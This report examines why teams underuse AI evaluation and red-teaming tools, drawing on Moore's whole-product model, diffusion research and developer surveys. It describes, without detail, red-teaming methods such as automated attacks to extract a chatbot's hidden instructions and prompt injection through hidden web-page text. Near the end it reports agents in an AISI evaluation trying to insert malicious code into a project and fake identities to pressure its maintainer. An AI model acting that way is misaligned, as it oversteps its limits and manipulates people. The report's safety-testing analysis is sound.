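# Moore's whole-product model and the adoption of AI evaluation and red-teaming tools

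## What do the whole-product model and diffusion theory say?

AI developers can download software, often for free, that tests AI systems for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Some of these tools ask a model thousands of questions and score the answers, while others try to trick a chatbot into revealing private data. Many teams never use them. Geoffrey Moore, a Silicon Valley marketing consultant, offered a general explanation for such neglect in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991; third edition 2014). He argued that most buyers want a finished solution and will pass over a good tool if they have to find the integration, documentation and support themselves. Moore uses the term "whole product" for the tool plus everything else the buyer needs. He built the idea on the diffusion of innovations, an older field of research on how new practices spread through a group of people.

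### How innovations spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers set out diffusion theory in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962 and in its fifth edition by 2003. The field grew out of research on farming. In a 1943 study of two Iowa communities, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked farmers when and why they had switched to hybrid seed corn. Most had first heard of it from a salesman, but they gave more weight to neighbours who had already planted it. Rogers found the same pattern in medicine, education and technology, where a few people try a new thing on its merits and the rest watch to see how they fare.

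Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt. If adoption dates follow a bell curve, the first 2.5% are innovators, who adopt at least two standard deviations ahead of the average. The next 13.5% are early adopters. The early majority (34%) and the late majority (34%) fall just before and just after the average, and the last 16% are laggards. These percentages follow from where Rogers divided the curve, so the five categories are segments of a continuous scale rather than separate kinds of people.

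Adopter groups differ in temperament on average. Henderson (2018), in *Innovation Diffusion in the Legal Industry*, describes Rogers's innovators as people with far-flung contacts and a tolerance for failure, whom their mainstream peers tend to distrust. Early adopters are more respected and want an advantage over their rivals. The early majority adopts a little sooner than average but seldom leads opinion, and the late majority waits until most others have moved.

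Rogers also asked why some innovations spread faster than others, and named five attributes that matter:

- Relative advantage: how much better the innovation seems than whatever it replaces.
- Compatibility: how well it fits the adopter's values, past experience and needs.
- Complexity: how hard it seems to understand and use. This is the only one of the five that slows adoption.
- Trialability: how easily someone can try it on a small scale before committing.
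- Visible results: how easily other people can see the benefits.

Henderson reports that, according to Rogers, these five explain between 49 and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. All five concern how adopters perceive an innovation, so the inventor's own view of its merits doesn't affect how fast it spreads.

A free testing tool does well on trialability, since an engineer can install it in an afternoon. Being free does little for the other attributes, so the tool may still be hard to use or fit badly with the way a team already works. Its results are especially hard to see, because a successful test often prevents an accident. Rogers used the term "preventive innovations" for steps people take now to lower the chance of an unwanted event later.

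Rogers also warned that researchers in his own field mostly study innovations that spread, and tend to assume that everyone should adopt them. Someone who believes AI teams should test more can easily make the same mistake and treat every refusal as an obstacle to remove, even though some are reasonable.

### From the core product to the whole product

Diffusion theory takes the innovation more or less as given, while marketing scholars looked more closely at what the customer is buying. Theodore Levitt of Harvard Business School argued in *Marketing Success Through Differentiation—of Anything* (1980) that even a seller of steel or wheat sells more than the material. He distinguished four levels of product. The generic product is the basic thing, such as the steel. The expected product adds the minimum that customers take for granted, such as delivery on the agreed day. The augmented product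 adds things customers hadn't thought to ask for, and the potential product covers anything the seller might still add to attract and keep them.

Moore applied the four levels to high technology. His generic product, which this report calls the core product, is what comes in the box and what the contract covers. Henderson illustrates the levels with an IBM personal computer and Microsoft's DOS operating system, which were on sale when Moore was writing the first edition. A buyer could do very little with these alone. She also needed a screen and some programs, and probably someone to call when the printer stopped working. Henderson places a customer hotline, advanced training and nearby service centres at the augmented level. The potential product of that 1991 machine might be today's computer, on which people stream films and play elaborate games.

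Moore then reduced the four levels to two for a company with a new product. The first is what the company ships, and the second is "whatever else the customers need in order to achieve the compelling reason to buy." Each item in the second level is a complement, and the core product and its complements make up the whole product. The seller need not make the complements, since a partner can supply them or the customer may already have them. But somebody must provide them, and Moore warned that customers blame the seller when nobody does. He wrote that the customer relationship carries a promise of a working result even if the contract does not.

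Buyers differ in how much of this work they will do themselves. Technical enthusiasts, Moore's version of the innovators, like taking new things apart and do not mind a missing manual. Visionaries, his early adopters, put up with gaps because they expect a breakthrough, and will pay for custom work to get it before their competitors. Pragmatists, his early majority, have other things to do, and a failed purchase reflects badly on them, so they ask about the supplier, the support and the fit with their existing systems. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Six Chasms in Need of Crossing* quotes a passage from Moore's later book *Inside the Tornado* in which he wrote that pragmatists want "a 100 percent solution to their problem" and want to see it working in production before they buy.

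Suppose a testing tool has no connection to the database where a company keeps its chatbot's conversations. An enthusiast writes the connection over a weekend and perhaps publishes it. A pragmatist with a release in three weeks estimates that the job will take four days, plus time to maintain the code afterwards, and decides against the tool, though the two may well agree about its quality.

A low price does not make up for the gap. In *Geoffrey Moore on finding your beachhead, crossing the chasm*, an interview with Lenny's Newsletter, Moore advised companies against discounts at this stage because a discount does not reduce the buyer's risk. It can add to the risk if the supplier saves money by cutting support. A free tool is the extreme case of a discount, and a pragmatist may reasonably wonder who will provide support for it.

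### What Moore takes for granted

Moore told companies to choose one narrow group of customers and complete the whole product for that group rather than for everyone, which few could afford. In a reply to the investor Martin Casado, he listed what a company needs to reach the mainstream: a compelling use case, a whole product that serves it, and a community of customers who talk to one another (quoted in Casado, 2019, *‘Crossing the Chasm’, in Practice*).

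Moore's definition of a market includes the last of these. *Why Geoffrey Moore believed in monolithic markets* (Fortune, 2011) quotes his definition, in which the members of a market share a set of needs and "reference each other when making a buying decision." By that standard, teams that build on AI do not form a single market. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes is unlikely to ask a games studio how it tests its characters' dialogue. In Moore's view, a visionary's recommendation will not help either, because pragmatists accept references only from other pragmatists and distrust visionaries as people who take risks and disrupt everyone around them.

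Casado's start-up sold networking software to financial firms in New York. Because New York's banks talked often with London's, he expected word of mouth to bring in British customers. But the British firms used different technology and relied on different partners, so the product was incomplete for them, though it had been complete in New York. Sorting this out took years. A reference from a similar firm therefore does little to help a sale if the two firms' systems differ.

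The compelling reason to buy differs from the other conditions because a company cannot supply it. The customer has to have a problem painful enough to pay to solve. Moore had companies score each possible use of a product from 1 to 5 for each person it would affect. A 3 is nice to have. A 4 gives the organisation a strategic benefit it could also get another way. A 5, a "must have", gives it a strategic benefit that nothing comparable can provide, and Moore told companies to look for the fives.

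Henderson ran this exercise for an imaginary start-up selling AI software to corporate legal departments. He scored compliance monitoring, which is fairly similar to safety testing, as a 5 for the chief executive and finance chief, a 4 for the general counsel, and a 2 for the ordinary lawyers and the paralegals. The scores are his own guesses, as Moore intended. Still, the split is easy to believe, because senior executives want protection from a scandal they would have to answer for, while their staff see monitoring as extra work.

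The whole-product model assumes that the customer has a compelling reason to buy. It defines complements as the things a customer needs to fulfil that reason, so a customer without one has no complements to list. More documentation, for example, would not make that customer want the tool. The assumption did no harm to Moore's readers, because a start-up that finds no pressing need among hospitals can try banks instead. People who want AI systems tested for the public's sake have less freedom to move on, because the teams that feel no need to test may be the ones whose systems most need it.

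### Is there a chasm?

Moore also argued that many products sell well to visionaries and then stall because of a gap between the early adopters and the early majority. This gap is the chasm in his book's title. On Rogers's percentages, it comes after about 16% of the market has adopted the product.

Rogers rejected the idea of a chasm. In the fifth edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* he wrote that "past research shows no support for this claim", since willingness to adopt is a continuous variable with no sharp breaks. Legal Evolution, a blog that Henderson edits, quotes that passage alongside one from the first edition of *Crossing the Chasm*, in which Moore said of his many examples, "I have no studies to back them up." Henderson accepts that the data do not support the chasm, but having worked at a start-up, he thinks the belief is useful because it makes a team concentrate on customers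 unlike themselves.

Marketing researchers later looked for evidence of a chasm in sales figures. If the early and mainstream markets hardly communicate, sales should rise, dip as the early market runs out of new buyers, and rise again once the mainstream starts buying. They called this dip a saddle. In *Riding the Saddle*, Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) simulated markets of individual buyers and varied how much early and mainstream buyers influenced each other. More than half of the simulated products went through a saddle when that influence was weak, but fewer than 5% did when it was nearly as strong as the influence within each group. The researchers also examined 32 real product markets in the United States and found saddles in up to half of them.

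In a follow-up, Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues (2006), in *Blazing Saddles*, wrote the mechanism down as two equations. *I* is the number of early-market buyers who have adopted so far, out of a possible Nᵢ, and *M* is the number of mainstream adopters, out of a possible Nₘ:

dI/dt = (pᵢ + qᵢ · I/Nᵢ) · (Nᵢ − I)

dM/dt = (pₘ + qₘ · M/(Nᵢ + Nₘ) + qᵢₘ · I/(Nᵢ + Nₘ)) · (Nₘ − M)

In each line, the last bracket is the number of people who have yet to adopt, and the first is the rate at which they adopt. The *p* terms stand for outside influences such as advertising, and the *q* terms for word of mouth. The dispute is about qᵢₘ, the influence of early adopters on the mainstream. In the pure form of Moore's chasm, qᵢₘ and pₘ are both zero, so *M* stays at zero and sales fall to zero once the early market is full. If qᵢₘ is small but positive, the mainstream starts late and slowly, and total sales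 dip before mainstream sales pick up. In the article's worked example, qᵢₘ is 0.07 and qₘ is 0.5, so an early adopter has about a seventh as much influence on a mainstream buyer as another mainstream buyer has. The early market makes up 16% of the total.

The authors fitted these equations to American sales of seven kinds of home electronics. The equations reproduced a fall in sales for personal computers, video recorders, video games and cordless phones. They produced only a delay for CD players and answering machines, and mobile phones had no clear saddle. This support is modest, and it is weaker still because the authors fixed pₘ at zero in advance to get stable estimates. That choice rules out the possibility that mainstream buyers were responding to advertising all along.

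*Getting a Grip on the Saddle* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2011) is the broadest test, covering sales of ten household products in 19 countries. Sales showed a saddle, a dip after the initial takeoff, in 148 of the 156 combinations of product and country. On average, the dip began nine years after takeoff, lasted eight years and took sales 29% below their earlier peak. Chandrasekaran and Tellis compared recessions, new technology and a chasm between groups of buyers as possible causes. They could not observe a chasm directly, so for each product they calculated the average share of the market that had adopted by the time of the dip in the other countries, and checked whether a dip became more likely as a country approached that share. It did for computers, DVD players, video recorders and video cameras, but not for refrigerators, washing machines and other kitchen and laundry goods, whose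 dips followed recessions and new technology.

Sales of consumer electronics tend to dip partway through their spread, and a gap between groups of buyers is one plausible cause. But the dip began on average when 26% of the market had adopted, well past the 16% at which Moore places the chasm. Chandrasekaran and Tellis also included only products whose sales had taken off, so their sample leaves out the products that matter most to Moore's argument, the ones that fail in the chasm. And how households buy video cameras is a poor guide to how companies decide whether to run free software.

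In *Crossing Market Chasms in the Age of AI*, published in Ivey Business Journal, Yannick Dillen of Vlerick Business School proposes a gap that Moore did not identify. He argues that AI has made software so cheap to build that even innovators are tired of similar-looking products, so a new product must now compete for their attention first. He gives no figures, but people who have tried to choose among AI testing tools may recognise the problem.

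The whole-product idea does not require a chasm. A team will adopt a free testing tool if the benefit it expects from testing, *b*, is greater than the cost of finding or building the missing complements, *c*. If both vary smoothly from team to team, as Rogers said willingness to adopt does, then each complement that someone supplies lowers *c* and brings in a few more teams, with no break in the adoption curve. But where *b* is close to zero, lowering *c* brings in few teams, if any. For AI testing tools, the size of *b* matters more than whether the curve has a gap at 16%.

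### The tools and their users

"AI testing tool" covers several kinds of software, which leave the user with different amounts of work. An evaluation harness is software for building and running custom tests. Inspect, a free harness from the UK AI Security Institute, requires the user to provide test inputs, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer. The scorer, often another AI model, checks whether each answer passes. A benchmark suite comes with its inputs and scoring rules already fixed. AgentHarm contains 110 harmful tasks, such as committing fraud, and measures whether an AI agent refuses them or carries them out. A benchmark suite can run inside a harness, as AgentHarm does in Inspect.

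Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its faults before someone else does. A red-teaming toolkit automates part of the work. With Microsoft's PyRIT, a user can set a goal, such as getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, and have an AI model write a series of attacks, adjusting each to the chatbot's last reply, while a scorer checks whether any has succeeded. Monitoring means recording and inspecting what a system does with real users after release. Langfuse, an open-source example, logs each request and response so staff can trace a bad answer to its cause.

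The potential users differ at least as much as the tools. A frontier developer trains the most capable models, as Anthropic does with Claude. An application developer builds a product on another company's model; Klarna, a Swedish payments company, built its customer-service assistant on OpenAI's models. A specialist evaluator, such as the American non-profit METR, exists mainly to test AI models. Judged by who has the time and skill to fill gaps in a tool, METR roughly matches Moore's enthusiast and Klarna his pragmatist, but a large company usually contains both types.

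Henderson stresses that adoption is much harder when the adopter is an organisation, because people who will never use the innovation have to agree to it. An engineer at a bank can install PyRIT on her own and add one to its download count. The bank has adopted it only when her team runs it before each release and somebody has the authority to delay a release because of what it finds.

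## How widely do AI developers use these tools?

Most application developers now monitor their AI systems, and about half test them before release. Estimates of how many also attack their own systems, to see whether someone could misuse them, range from about 5% to more than 39%, depending on whom researchers counted and how. Frontier developers test for dangerous behaviour, often with tools they built themselves. The evidence is thin. Much of it comes from surveys of volunteers, and two of the largest were run by companies that sell testing tools or services.

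"Use" also covers four different things. An engineer may download a tool, or her team may run it regularly. The team may test for quality, such as whether an airline's chatbot quotes the right baggage fee, or for safety, such as whether a stranger can get it to reveal another passenger's booking. Promptfoo, for example, runs both ordinary evaluations and attacks, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), so a team that uses it may not be testing for safety.

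### Monitoring and evaluation

The clearest figures on monitoring come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, an open survey that drew 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. LangChain makes software for building AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or sending emails. It also sells LangSmith, a tool for monitoring and evaluating them. Among respondents, 89% had some form of monitoring. Only 52.4% ran offline evaluations, which test the system on prepared inputs, and 37.3% ran online evaluations, which score its answers to real users.

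LangChain's headline compares the 89% of respondents who did any kind of monitoring with the 52% who did one particular kind of evaluation. Since 29.5% did not evaluate at all, about 70% did so in some way, which makes the gap about 18 percentage points instead of 37. Among respondents whose agents were already in production, 94% monitored them and 77% evaluated them.

All these figures are probably higher than they would be for AI developers in general. Almost two-thirds of the respondents worked in technology, and many mentioned building agents with LangChain's own software. People who answer a survey from a monitoring company are likely to care about monitoring. LangChain also reports the results as shares of organisations, but it counted individual responses, and several may have come from the same company.

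Monitoring probably leads because it helps with debugging, which every team has to do. LangChain notes that teams cannot reliably debug failures unless they can see how an agent reasons and acts. When a customer complains that a chatbot promised her a refund, an engineer can use the log to find which step went wrong, and he quickly sees the benefit. The value of testing before release is harder to appreciate, because a team that finds no faults may feel it has wasted its time.

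Monitoring also takes less work to set up. A team can log every conversation without deciding what a good answer looks like, whereas a test needs inputs and a scorer. Weak demand for testing or a lack of complements would therefore make monitoring more common than testing, and LangChain's figures are consistent with either explanation.

The 52% also does not measure the use of evaluation tools, since a team could fairly say that it runs evaluations if its product manager reads fifty answers before each release. Among the respondents who evaluated their agents, about 60% used human review and 53% used an AI model as a judge.

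### How application developers check quality

Interviews give a better idea of what teams do instead of formal testing. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users and surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Companies including Google, Amazon and IBM funded the work. In the article's summary, the figure of 75% of teams forgoing formal benchmarks refers to 15 of the 20 interviewed teams. These 15 had no curated set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different users two versions of a product. The other five had made their own sets, mostly from old test cases, logs and support tickets.

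The survey results also support this. Among respondents, 74% relied on people to check their agents' output and 52% used an AI judge, but only 31 people with deployed systems answered that question.

Inexperience is unlikely to explain why so many of these teams had no test set. Pan and colleagues began with contacts at large technology companies that do AI research, and every team had brought an agent to at least the pilot stage. Many teams had a person check the output anyway. In one case, an agent suggests a fix for a fault in a computer system, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. A test set may add little for a team like that, so some of the low use of formal tests is probably reasonable.

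Young companies have less formal evaluation in place. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026, of 27 AI product companies with ties to a startup accelerator. Seven of them (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria, and nine checked a few sample answers by hand. Only three had a structured test set with automatic scoring. At 19 companies (70.4%), developers did the testing as a side task, and three companies left it to their users after release.

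With only 27 companies, each one moves the percentages by almost four points, and 23 of the 50 that Lu and colleagues invited did not take part. The researchers were also building their own benchmark, which gave them a reason to look for gaps. Still, 17 of the 27 companies had low confidence that changing their product's model or prompt had improved the product. That supports the missing-complements explanation, at least for quality, because these companies have a problem they want to solve but no reliable way to solve it.

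Barr Yaron, an investor at the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, found a similar pattern in a larger survey of 1,048 people, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, which she ran with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Respondents named evaluation more often than any other problem with their software tools. Their most common method was an informal "vibe" review, in which someone tries the system and judges it by feel. They were also more inclined to build evaluations in-house than most other parts of their systems. Evaluation could therefore become much more common without any particular tool gaining many users.

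Open-source code offers a check on survey answers. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Methods designed for the unpredictable output of AI models, such as the DeepEval library, appeared only about 1% of the time. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts, such as the tools an agent calls, and less than 5% into the part where the model decides what to do. Prompts, the written instructions that steer the model, appeared in about 1% of tests.

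A project can have thousands of tests that still miss many faults. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten popular open-source agents and found that, on average, existing tests ran only 44% of the lines of code that handle the model's output. When the researchers planted faults in that code, the tests caught about a third of them.

Neither study looked at safety, and companies may keep their best tests private. Hasan and colleagues studied unit tests, which are quick checks on a single piece of code, so they could have missed teams that run DeepEval separately. Still, the 1% figure directly measures how rarely developers build such methods into their everyday testing.

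### Testing for safety

Application developers mostly worry about quality. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put correct answers ahead of security. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, 16 of the 27 companies named unstable output as a core technical challenge, and four named safety or compliance. Security seems to matter more at large companies. LangChain found that respondents at companies with more than 2,000 employees named security the second-biggest barrier to putting agents into production, after quality.

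Developers give a more positive picture when researchers ask them about safety directly. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who build software on models that others trained, and 14 mentioned testing their models for safety. The researchers then surveyed 86 more developers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents rated how much they do several activities, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"), and safety testing averaged 3.07.

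That average is hard to translate into a share of teams, and people tend to overstate their good habits when surveyed about them. Gao and colleagues also counted reliability and privacy as part of safety, so some of this testing is what other surveys would call quality testing. The tests vary a great deal. One interviewee's team picked some questions at random and checked whether the model answered them safely. Eight of the 18 interviewees trusted their model suppliers to handle at least some of the safety work.

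Respondents tested more for bad model behaviour, such as biased or unreliable answers (3.22), than for misuse (2.94). To check whether these priorities match real failures, Gao and colleagues sorted the 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm and near-harm from AI. Half involved unreliable systems, 31% careless or unintended use, and 28% malicious use, with some cases in more than one group. Misuse is common enough to deserve more testing than it gets. The comparison is rough, though, because the database includes driverless cars and other systems that few respondents are likely to build.

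Applause, a company that sells testing services, surveyed software professionals in February and March 2026 for *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026), recruiting some of them from its own community of testers. About 1,200 people answered the question on testing techniques. Applause reports that 39% used human-led red teaming and 23% used automated red teaming. A team can do both, so the share that does at least one is between 39% and 62%.

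Applause's survey a year earlier put red teaming at 33%, according to DEVOPSdigest's *The State of Digital Quality in AI 2025* (2025). That figure did not separate human-led from automated work, so it is unclear how much the practice has grown. Respondents may also disagree on what the term means. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of practitioners, found two main ideas of red teaming and that people's views varied with their training and research background.

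Evidence from code suggests a much lower figure. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub as of May 2026. They sorted the tests into overlapping groups:

| Type of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
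| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like scenarios | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or red-team tests | 8 | 5.1% |

The 60.5% and the 5.1% measure different kinds of safety testing. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests that check whether a fixed rule works, in this case that the agent cannot open forbidden sites. A prompt-injection test checks whether an attacker can steer the agent with instructions hidden in a web page or file that it reads. Only eight projects had such tests.

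The 5% and Applause's 39% can both be right. Applause surveyed people at companies, including professional testers, while Dai and colleagues looked at open-source projects, many of which have no security staff. Red teaming by hand may also leave nothing in the code, since a person can spend a day trying to trick a chatbot and report problems without writing any tests. Applause's figure is the better guide to how many teams have ever tried an attack, and the 5% is the better guide to how many open-source projects repeat such attacks automatically as their software changes.

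Many developers try to keep agents safe by limiting what they can do. At least 143 of the 157 projects had approval or authorisation controls, such as requiring a person to confirm certain actions. Yaron found that human approval and limits on permissions were the leading controls, even as the share of agent builders who let their agents change data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. If a person must approve every payment, the team has less reason to test whether an attacker can trick the agent into making one. But Dai and colleagues found that projects often guard one route to an action and leave another less protected. Red teaming might reveal these less protected routes before an attacker uses them.

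### Frontier developers

The companies that train the most capable models do much more safety testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish reports on their major models, often called system cards, which describe safety tests and their results. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, describes red teaming as common practice before release. The attackers may be subject experts, paid crowdworkers or other AI models. Some developers look for any harmful behaviour they can find, while others check for a particular danger, such as a risk to national security. Developers also run benchmark suites, and some pay outsiders who find flaws after release.

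Much of this work happens in-house. Microsoft (2025) described how its red team tests products such as Copilot for security flaws, psychosocial harms, and dangerous capabilities such as producing hazardous content. The team originally built PyRIT, now one of the best-known public red-teaming tools, for its own use. In *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone*, published by the research firm Gartner in July 2026, Schmidt and Xu (2026) described GPT-Red, a newer internal tool that automatically attacks AI systems to test them. They advised other AI vendors to prepare for similar expectations from customers and regulators.

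Some in-house testing is visible in public code. Dai and colleagues' sample includes Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Google wrote evaluations of whether the agent picks the right sequence of tools, and tests of whether it avoids destructive commands.

But a company that trains its own models does not always test its software thoroughly. Of the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, Kimi Code, from the Chinese model developer Moonshot AI, was the best tested. Its tests ran 93% of the code that handles model output. Tests for RD-Agent, a Microsoft research project, ran 5% of that code, the lowest share.

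An application developer that has never installed an evaluation tool may be doing no organised testing, but a frontier developer that hasn't installed it probably has its own version. It probably also has staff to write the test data and maintain the software, so in Moore's terms it can supply its own complements.

It is harder to judge how well frontier developers test. Their methods differ and they often keep the details private, so outsiders cannot easily compare their red teaming. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that safety benchmarks and policies for responsible AI had spread, but that progress was uneven and slower than AI deployment.

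### Downloads and regular use

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* lists PyRIT, Nvidia's Garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted automated red-teaming tools. Download counts are a poor measure of how many teams use each tool, though they could help rank them. A company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day when rebuilding software, and the counts also include one-off trials.

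Surveys have the opposite weakness, because they mostly cover practices rather than tools. A respondent who told LangChain that her team runs offline evaluations might use LangSmith, Inspect or a spreadsheet, so the 52% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these teams that used a dedicated tool for offline evaluations.

None of these studies reports how many companies run PyRIT, or any other safety-testing tool, before each release and act on the results. Applause comes closest. It asked how organisations decide that an AI feature is ready for release, and for 46% the main factors were usability and how people felt about the feature.

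## What does a team need besides the tool itself?

Suppose a bank has built a customer-service assistant on another company's model. It answers questions about fees, looks up balances and can freeze a lost card. Three engineers, a product manager and a former call-centre supervisor look after it. They want to know whether the assistant gives customers wrong information or reveals one customer's details to another, and they have downloaded a free toolkit for running tests.

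The toolkit is the core product. The table lists the ten complements the team needs before a first round of testing is of much use to the bank, and the working hours each might take. The bank and the hours are invented, and only the rough proportions matter.

| What the team needs | Who supplies it now | Hours (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The toolkit, installed and learned | The toolkit's developer | 8 |
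| A threat model | The team, with the bank's fraud and compliance staff | 24 |
| A connection to the assistant | The team's engineers | 30 |
| Relevant test data | Researchers publish general sets; the team writes the rest | 80 |
| A trustworthy scorer | The toolkit includes one; the team has to check it | 60 |
| Safe isolation | Free sandbox software and the bank's IT department | 20 |
| Computing and credentials | The model's supplier and the bank's IT department | 16 |
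| Readable logs | Mostly the toolkit | 12 |
| A place in the release process | The bank's managers | 30 |
| A way to fix faults | The team and the model's supplier | 70 |
| A report others accept | The team, without an agreed format | 30 |
| Total | | 380 |

The whole job takes 380 hours, which would keep all five people busy for two weeks. Installing and learning the toolkit takes 8 of those hours, or about 2%. That share understates the toolkit's worth, since the engineers might need a month or more to write such software themselves.

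### Choosing a toolkit

The team first has to pick a toolkit, and the options differ in how much work they leave for the team. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 resources for AI red teaming. Eighteen could run tests on a system directly, while the other five could only assist testers, for example by generating prompts for them to try. CSET found the resources through people who do red teaming, so they are not a random sample.

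CSET places the tools on a scale from convenient to customisable. Garak is near the convenient end because it works like a benchmark suite and can run many tests at once. Tools of this kind often calculate an attack success rate, the share of tests the system failed. But Garak focuses on prompt injection, and a fixed set of inputs cannot adapt to the system's replies. Someone also has to add new attacks as they appear, and CSET found that many existing tools have no active developer to do so.

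Inspect is near the other end. It can test many kinds of AI system for many kinds of fault, but users must supply the test data and write the code for custom tests. CSET warns that a team without programmers may be limited to a tool's built-in tests, even if the tool is a flexible harness.

Garak might show the bank within a day how its assistant handles some known tricks, but it would not reveal that the assistant misquotes the overdraft fee. Inspect could test for both once the team had done the work in the table. A pragmatist would want a tool with Inspect's range and Garak's convenience, but nobody offers one for a particular bank's assistant.

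The tool's interface also affects who can take part. The former call-centre supervisor is the best judge of a bad answer, but she may not be able to use a Python library or a terminal. A graphical interface would suit her better, though CSET notes that such interfaces tend to be rigid and awkward for large amounts of data.

The team also needs the tool to keep working. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming tools are largely research code, which often lacks regular maintenance and cannot handle testing at the scale of a live product. The paper contrasts this with ordinary cybersecurity, where collections such as Kali Linux bundle many well-maintained tools that work together. The criticism is probably less fair to Garak and PyRIT, which are backed by Nvidia and Microsoft, than to code that a doctoral student published with a paper.

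### Preparing the tests

A team needs a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause which harm, through which weakness. CSET explains its importance with the example of a bank that hires testers to try to break into its vault. The bank should give them lockpicks if it fears burglars, or staff files if it fears a con artist who talks an employee into opening the door. Testers with the wrong equipment may fail to get in and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

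A team testing the assistant faces a similar choice. A fraudster who wants someone else's balance will behave very differently from an honest customer who asks about a fee and believes a wrong answer. Each case needs its own tests and its own definition of failure. Every tool has some threat model built into the data and types of interaction it supports, so a team that doesn't choose its own adopts the tool developer's without noticing.

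Many teams seem to skip the planning stage, in which testers and the system's owner agree on scope. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported this stage. Some teams may have planned without reporting it, but the bank still could not learn much about planning from these papers. Its own fraud and compliance staff are a better source.

The engineers have to write code that connects the tool to the whole assistant, sends each test through it, and collects the reply and any action the assistant took. The assistant consists of a model, the bank's instructions, a store of policy documents, a login system and software that can freeze cards. Sinha and colleagues criticise red-teaming tools for concentrating on the model and ignoring much of the software around it. If the bank tested only the model, it might learn that the model refuses to discuss other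 people's accounts, but not whether the login system gives the model access to them.

A team needs test data, and public data sets are tempting because they save much of the work of writing it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 practitioners, ten of whom reused existing data. Some had found little else available, and others wanted to compare their results with earlier papers. They usually adopted the data's definitions of harm too. One interviewee, however, removed 100 prompts about copyright from HarmBench, a well-known set, because he disagreed with their labels.

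Reused sets can also contain less variety than their size suggests. An interviewee who worked with BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, found that many of its entries reworded the same request. Most of the practitioners examined single questions and answers, and only three tested longer conversations, the kind a bank's customers have.

One interviewee said he instead chose data to suit the application he was testing, such as an insurance company's system or a customer-service agent. That is closer to what the bank needs, but it takes longer. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about what data is available than about how companies use it.

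The 80 hours in the table are enough for about 150 test conversations at half an hour each, including time to look up the right answer in the bank's terms. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that experienced open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task in its benchmark for coding agents. Programming tasks need more elaborate grading than questions about fees, but half an hour per conversation is still not generous.

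### Running and scoring them

A team needs a way to score the tested model's answers. Over half of the testing tools in CSET's survey used an AI model for this. An AI scorer understands meaning better than a program that searches for forbidden words, and it works much faster than a person. One interviewee in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had run a contest that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. But AI scorers make mistakes, and CSET found no discussion of their reliability in the tools' documentation. It also found no tool with built-in support for human scoring.

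A small error rate can distort the results when real failures are rare. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, and 20 reveal something they shouldn't. A scorer that catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will flag 18 of the 20, plus 49 of the 980 harmless answers. The team would see a failure rate of 6.7% instead of 2%, and almost three in four of the flagged answers would be false alarms. The engineers might stop checking flagged answers after reading a few dozen false alarms.

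Some answers are hard for anyone to judge. Interviewees described replies that refused a request and then granted it, and others that looked dangerous but contained useless information. At the bank, a model might decline to discuss an account and then mention its last four digits. To find out whether the scorer handles such cases, two people at the bank would have to grade a few hundred answers and compare their verdicts with the scorer's. The toolkit's developer cannot do this for them, because the result depends on the bank's rules.

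*Isolation.* A test can do damage if the system can take actions. The bank needs to test a copy of the assistant with invented customers, because a test on the live one could freeze a real customer's card. For AI agents that run code, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a free toolkit that keeps their actions inside a sandbox, an environment with limited access to outside systems and data.

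Isolation is difficult even for specialists. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AI agents in one of AISI's own evaluations in July 2026 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and to create fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. A customer-service assistant is much less capable of such actions, so the bank can manage with simpler precautions.

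*Computing and credentials.* Models can answer the same question differently each time, so one run of each test is seldom enough. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a single run will miss it 95% of the time, and the team would need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A set of 150 test conversations would then require 8,850 runs, all of which the scorer has to judge.

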